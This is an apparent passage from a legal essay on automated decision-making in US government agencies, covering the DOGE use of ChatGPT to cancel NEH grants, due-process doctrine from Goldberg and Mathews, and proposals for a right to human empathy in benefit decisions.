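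He goes further and argues that an agency could include race or sex in its data as long as it does not state the algorithm's objective in terms of a protected class. Because the model would combine race with many other variables, a challenger would find it "hard, if not impossible," to show that race had determined any particular result. He adds that designers can adjust an algorithm to reduce bias, sometimes with little loss of accuracy, but nobody can adjust an official's unconscious bias in the same way.

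This part of the essay is harder to defend since *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down admissions programs that used race as one factor among many. An agency that includes a column for race in its data has chosen to classify people by race, and a court might object to that without tracing the effect on anyone's result. The adjustments are also risky, because designers who correct for bias by setting a different threshold for each race write race into the objective, which violates Coglianese's own condition. It is safer to leave race out of the model and use it only afterwards to compare error rates between groups, although other variables, such as home address, can carry much of the same information.

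### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025, staff of DOGE, the cost-cutting team, ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. On May 7, 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the DOGE staff had acted unlawfully.

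President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated recent grants by how closely they related to these subjects, and then two DOGE employees with no background in the humanities took over. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all to DEI," requesting a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

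ChatGPT's answer was yes for a whaling museum, an edition of ancient Roman laws and some old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It was also yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading program for veterans in West Texas. The NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, asked DOGE to spare some of the grants and told Fox that "it's your decision." DOGE rejected his request and sent the termination letters under his name.

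McMahon ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing grant recipients for viewpoints it disliked and for their association with the Biden administration. The judge also ruled that the government had violated equal protection, and that DOGE had no power to end the grants because Congress had given authority over them to the NEH's chairperson.

She did not decide the APA claim. The Supreme Court had issued two emergency orders in 2025 suggesting that some APA suits over canceled grants belong in the court that hears contract claims against the government. One group of plaintiffs conceded that the orders seemed to rule out their APA claims. It was also unclear whether the APA covers DOGE, which is part of the Executive Office of the President. So the arbitrary-and-capricious test, the main tool courts would use to supervise automated agencies in Coglianese's account,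 played no part in the result.

The government's lawyers tried to distance Fox from ChatGPT's answers, which he had called an "intermediary step." McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument," and that its classifications become the government's own when officials adopt them. This fits Coglianese's thermometer analogy rather well, since an inspector who relies on a thermometer is responsible for the reading.

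The equal protection holding is more awkward for Coglianese. Fox's prompt did not mention race or sex, so on a literal reading it met Coglianese's condition, but the court still ruled against the government. ChatGPT had given its reasons in plain English, for example that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white men killed Black Americans during Reconstruction, concerned "Black civil rights." Fox testified that he agreed with the label because the film focused on a single race. An ordinary predictive model does not produce written reasons, so Coglianese may still be right that its critics would struggle to find proof. Fox had also left other evidence by searching the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay."

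This holding may be the easiest to attack because the labels described the projects' topics, not who received the money. The government denied classifying anyone by a protected characteristic. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, is considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### What went wrong at the NEH

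DOGE met none of Coglianese's conditions. Its staff had no authority from Congress over the grants. They never defined their objective precisely, and it conflicted with the statute, which directs the NEH to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities. There is no sign that they tested ChatGPT's answers. A human was in the loop, but the government could not name one case in which Fox disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and kept the grant, which strongly illustrates Dooling's argument.

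Because Coglianese defends only responsible automation, the case does not refute him, but it exposes a gap in the principal-agent argument. Fox's colleague testified that DOGE moved fast so that government employees could not start "dragging their feet." The White House would regard slow employees as shirking, but Congress, which wrote the statute, would regard some of them as doing their jobs. An agency answers to both, and when they disagree, software that follows instructions exactly gives more power to whoever writes the instructions. A large staff that argues and delays is a nuisance to a president who is following the law, but it also makes it harder for a president to break the law.

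Coglianese can take some comfort that McMahon needed no new law about AI. Existing law worked, though slowly. She froze the grant money in 2025, but her final ruling came 13 months after the letters, and it ordered the government to withdraw them but not to pay. The law also worked only because the plaintiffs found out what had happened. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to. The plaintiffs included three national scholarly associations with lawyers to press for those documents, while most people who lose a benefit have less legal help.

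## Fair procedure and a right to human empathy

Someone who loses a benefit and cannot afford a lawyer depends mainly on the agency's own procedure to correct a mistake. Coglianese expects automated agencies to satisfy procedural due process easily. This worries him because an agency could do so without any official talking to the people whose payments it stops.

### From *Goldberg* to *Mathews*

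In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court rejected a procedure that relied on paperwork. Many welfare recipients could not write well enough to argue their own case, and the Court did not think a caseworker could argue it for them. It required that recipients be allowed to appear in person before the official who would decide their case and to question the witnesses against them. Most important to the Court was the risk that a family wrongly cut off from welfare might have nothing to live on while it waited for an appeal.

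Six years later came the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his Social Security payments stopped. He could have a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but a final decision would take more than a year. He argued that the hearing should come first. The Court disagreed, and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

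- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient. Doctors can also put their findings in writing, so an oral hearing would probably correct few mistakes. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

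### How an automated agency would fare

Coglianese thinks automation would pass this test "quite easily." Software does not change how much a claimant needs the money, and it should reduce errors and costs, which helps the agency on the other two factors.

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr were more guarded. They conceded that *Goldberg* might still rule out machine learning for welfare benefits, and they searched past cases for an error rate that courts would accept. The Court in *Mathews* accepted 3.3 percent, and a later court accepted 4.4 percent. Judges have objected to rates of 50 percent or more. Courts have drawn no clear line between those extremes. One trial court called 19 percent a slight risk, while a dissenting justice called 12 percent a high one. Coglianese and Lehr concluded that an algorithm with an error rate below 5 percent would probably be safe.

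The court figures are mostly reversal rates, which leave out people who wrongly lost benefits and never appealed. They also vary with the group counted. In *Mathews*, the rate was 3.3 percent of all the agency's adverse decisions but 58.6 percent among people who reached a later stage of appeal. An algorithm's error rate on test cases should include everyone, so it may look worse than a reversal rate even if the algorithm is more accurate. Coglianese and Lehr suggest a trial period with a delay before benefits stop, during which people could ask for a hearing and the agency could count how often it had to reverse its decisions.

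Coglianese's "quite easily" has another difficulty, because the second factor concerns only wrongful deprivation. In the invented validation trial above, the system made 30 fewer errors than the officials but five more wrongful denials. If it showed the same pattern when stopping existing benefits, it would do worse than the officials on the second factor, despite being more accurate overall.

Coglianese and Lehr think the harder problem may be cross-examination. A claimant can ask a doctor why he thinks she can lift 20 pounds, but few claimants or their lawyers could question a statistical model. They propose that independent experts examine the system, probably when the agency first adopts it by rule. This is a sensible way to find flaws in the model, but it moves the argument to a proceeding held before the claimant had any reason to attend.

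### A conversation that changes nothing

Suppose an agency is about to stop a woman's benefit of $12,000 a year, and there is a 6 percent chance that it is making a mistake. For $50 it could have someone check her medical records again, which would reduce the chance to 5 percent. Or for $50 an official could phone her, listen to her and explain what happens next. The call never changes the decision. On a simple reading of *Mathews*, a safeguard is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the stake:

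second check: 0.01 × $12,000 = $120

phone call: 0 × $12,000 = $0

Only the second check is worth its cost. The phone call would be worth nothing even if she stood to lose $12 million.

Judges do not decide cases this way. In *Mathews*, the Court warned that "bare statistics" rarely settle whether a procedure is fair, and that more is involved than weighing costs against one group's interests. It also repeated that people must have a chance to be heard "in a meaningful manner." So Coglianese exaggerates a little when he calls the test "almost entirely devoid" of attention to listening. But the Court saw listening as a way for claimants to present their case, and it used the prospect of fewer mistakes to decide how much of it they should get.

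The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dixon v. Love* (1977) closely resembles the invented phone call. Illinois had revoked a truck driver's license under a points system that made most such decisions automatic. The driver did not dispute his speeding convictions, so the Court concluded he wanted to appear in person only to ask for leniency. An appearance "might make the licensee feel that he has received more personal attention," it wrote, but would protect no substantive right. He could still have had a full hearing after losing the license, so the case was only about timing. *Dixon* supports Coglianese's complaint better than *Mathews* does, though his essay does not cite *Dixon*.

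### How consistent are human hearings?

Coglianese does not defend hearings as a way of reaching the right answer. His main evidence is a 2011 study by TRAC, a research group at Syracuse University, which analyzed close to two million Social Security claims. TRAC reasoned that judges in the same office should grant similar shares of claims because cases are assigned to them at random. But among the 15 most active judges in one office, the share granted ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. In *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts*, TRAC concluded that in many offices a claimant's chances often depended more on the judge than on the case.

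The Social Security Administration responded angrily in its *Statement on Second Flawed Report from Syracuse University* (2011), which called the study "unsupportable grandstanding" and said that judges were bound to differ because Congress had made them independent. A week later, TRAC (2011) published a point-by-point reply.

A spread in grant rates implies that many decisions were wrong, although it does not show which ones. Suppose two judges with large, similar caseloads grant 10 and 90 percent of claims, and every claim has a right answer. If half the claimants qualify, each judge gets at least 40 percent of cases wrong. If 90 percent qualify, the strict judge gets at least 80 percent wrong, even if the generous one makes no mistakes. The two judges' average error rate is at least 40 percent whatever share of claimants qualifies. But those grant rates are the extremes of one office,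 and most judges were presumably closer together.

Appeals to the federal courts may not fix this, because Krent and Morris found the same kind of inconsistency among the federal judges and magistrates who review disability decisions. Software would treat identical files identically, which would be an improvement for claimants whose results now depend on which judge is assigned, though its decisions could still be consistently wrong.

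### A human decision or human empathy

Coglianese uses "empathy" mostly to describe what officials do when they listen, express concern, acknowledge a person's predicament and offer help. He does not require them to feel anything in particular, which is sensible because no court could verify their feelings. In his 2022 essay for The Regulatory Review, he imagined a new class of civil servants called "empathy workers" and limited the right to people facing "life-altering decisions," which excludes routine transactions such as reserving a campsite.

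The better-known proposal is a right to a human decision. The European Union's data protection law gives people the right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court held that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender could safely live in the community. In 2022 the White House proposed letting people opt out of automated systems "where appropriate."

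In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, tested four possible justifications for such a right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part, the quality of the reasoning, and wider effects on society. He found that none supports a general right. He would not let machines make morally charged judgments or handle tasks where there is nothing suitable to predict. For other decisions, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," made by a system that is accurate and respects due process, privacy and equality.

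Coglianese agrees with most of this. His own objections to a right to a human decision are that human decisions often lack empathy, and that people would have to accept all the errors and biases of officials to get one benefit of dealing with them. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he predicts that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision.

But Huq's argument also raises two problems for a right to human empathy. He thinks a machine may respect a person's dignity better, because describing one's failings to a powerful stranger can be humiliating. He also suspects that people want human contact partly because they are used to it. The first point is a good reason to let claimants decline to talk to a person, which Coglianese could easily accept. The second could weaken the case for the right over time, although people who have just lost their income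 may still want to talk to someone.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and may never be. They add that relying on what can be counted changes the nature of the decision. If they are right, providing a kind listener after the decision is too late, since what the listener hears should have affected the result. Coglianese cites *Goldberg* as a model for courts that want to require more engagement, but the case supports the objection on this point, because the welfare recipients won the right to speak to the official who would decide.

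### Mercy and forgiveness

Coglianese addresses this problem in a note to his essay, acknowledging that compassion may sometimes call for an official to override the system. He fears that such exceptions will become so common that the rule has little effect, so he suggests limiting overrides to cases in which the system's reported confidence is low.

Suppose the system pays anyone whose probability of qualifying is at least 50 percent, so a claimant at 45 percent narrowly misses. If the probabilities are accurate, 45 of every 100 such claimants do qualify, and paying all of them would prevent 45 wrongful denials but cause 55 wrongful payments. That is worthwhile if a wrongful denial is at least about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful payment. But an agency that believes this should lower its threshold. An official can improve on the system only by learning a fact about the claimant that the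 system did not have.

The system's confidence is also a poor guide to who deserves mercy. If a man misses a filing deadline because his wife is dying, the system's confidence that he missed it will be nearly total. The Illinois truck driver's record was equally clear, and he wanted only leniency. Neither man could get it under Coglianese's limit.

Overrides can also make decisions worse. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that mainly wealthy parents use an appeals process for automated school grades. If they persuade officials to raise correct grades, errors increase.

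*Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás 2022) gives mercy a larger place. Sofia Ranchordás, a European public law scholar, understands empathy as seeing things from the citizen's point of view, and worries most about people who are ill, poor, old or bad with computers. Her "administrative empathy" begins before any decision, when agencies should ask whether to automate at all, simplify their forms, fill in information they already have and keep offline alternatives. After a decision, they should sometimes forgive honest mistakes, for example by excusing a missed deadline or allowing more time for evidence.

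She has precedents for this. In 2018 France created a right to make a first-time mistake. In 2020 the Netherlands' highest administrative court excused people who missed a deadline because the notice was under an obscure tab on a government website. Ranchordás does not want routine exceptions, and she does not think people should always be able to speak to an official. But her proposal would do more for the man who missed his deadline than Coglianese's would, because it could change the outcome.

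The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a strong argument for her approach. Tax authorities, partly using a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their entire allowances. Some families went bankrupt or lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The parents could go to human judges, but for years those judges read the statute as strictly as the tax office did. More sympathetic listening would have helped these families little unless somebody had also been willing to bend the rule.

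### Being heard by someone who cannot change the result

Coglianese's proposal assumes that a conversation can be valuable even if it has no effect on the decision. He relies on research into procedural justice, which finds that people's views of an authority depend on how it treats them as well as on what they get.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested almost exactly this assumption in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They had students work toward a target that an experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only after the experimenter had set the target, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the target thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. So being heard seems to matter for its own sake, but it matters more when it might change the outcome. However, much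 less is at stake in a laboratory task than when someone may lose their income, and a claimant who discovers that the friendly official had no power may feel cheated.

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that participants rated legal proceedings with human judges as fairer than those with AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. The preference for human judges also seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the parties would be heard. This fits poorly with Coglianese's expectation that machines will be more accurate than people but worse at listening. If the public came to trust the machines' accuracy, much of the preference might disappear.

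### Are people better at empathy?

Coglianese wrote in 2021 that humans "will still be good at listening," and repeated it in 2024. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) casts doubt on whether they are better at it than machines, at least in writing. Across four experiments, 556 participants read about people's experiences and compared replies from an AI with replies from humans. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the humans were trained crisis responders and even when participants knew which replies came from the AI.

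In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, however, Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated replies as more empathic and supportive when told that a person had written them. An AI wrote all the replies in the nine studies, which had 6,282 participants. People who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings, and people who wanted emotional engagement tended to choose a human.

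Together, the studies suggest that machines can produce better sympathetic words, but that people value the same words more when they come from a person. I think this preference is a better basis for a right to *human* empathy than Coglianese's claim about human skill. It also means that an agency would defeat the purpose of such a right by having staff read out AI-written sympathetic scripts. However, neither study involved people dealing with an agency that had just cut off their money, and someone in that position may care more about quickly reaching anyone who can help.

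### Will anyone have time to listen?

Coglianese hopes that automation will free officials from paperwork so that they can spend more time with the public. He quotes a report's estimate that federal employees spend only 2 percent of their time, or about 48 minutes of a 40-hour week, communicating with people outside their agencies. That is an average across the whole workforce, including many people whose jobs involve no public contact, but it still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

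Whether automation gives the public more time with employees depends on how the agency uses the hours it saves. Suppose an office's 100 employees together spend 80 hours a week talking to the public, and software takes over a tenth of their work, or 400 hours a week. If the agency keeps everyone and uses the saved time for conversations, it can offer 480 hours a week. If it cuts ten jobs and the other 90 employees work as before, it will offer 72.

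Michigan took the second course with MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. According to Ranchordás, the state cut more than 400 workers and wrongly accused about 34,000 people, some of whom faced demands for as much as $187,000. The agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered. MiDAS fails Coglianese's conditions for responsible automation because it was badly inaccurate, but better accuracy alone would not have provided staff to answer those calls.

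Recent federal policy also points toward smaller staffs. In February 2025, the Social Security Administration announced that it would cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called having a person oversee AI tools "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." The official was discussing software oversight, but an agency without enough staff to check its AI tools is also unlikely to hire people to provide empathy.

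### What a court could order

Coglianese would have courts ask whether an interest is important enough to require "supplemental engagement and assistance," but he does not say what they should order if it is. A court cannot order an official to care, but it could order an agency to offer a phone call or meeting before it stops a benefit, to answer its help line within a set time, or to have someone help claimants correct their records. Claimants could tell whether the agency had complied.

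The legal basis would be harder to find. Under *Mathews*, help with correcting records counts because it prevents mistakes, but a conversation that changes nothing does not. The opinion also requires judges to give substantial weight to agencies' good-faith views about what procedure is fair. A court would therefore have to recognize a new interest in being heard, which *Dixon* would make difficult. It would be easier for Congress, which could require the service by statute and pay for the staff.

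In his 2024 restatement in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese still described the right as something courts "could" define, and he named no court or legislature that had adopted it. European data protection law already has something similar. For some automated decisions, it entitles people to human intervention, to express their point of view, and to contest the result. But Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review. A right to human empathy would also need a way to judge quality, or agencies could satisfy it with a brief, scripted phone call.
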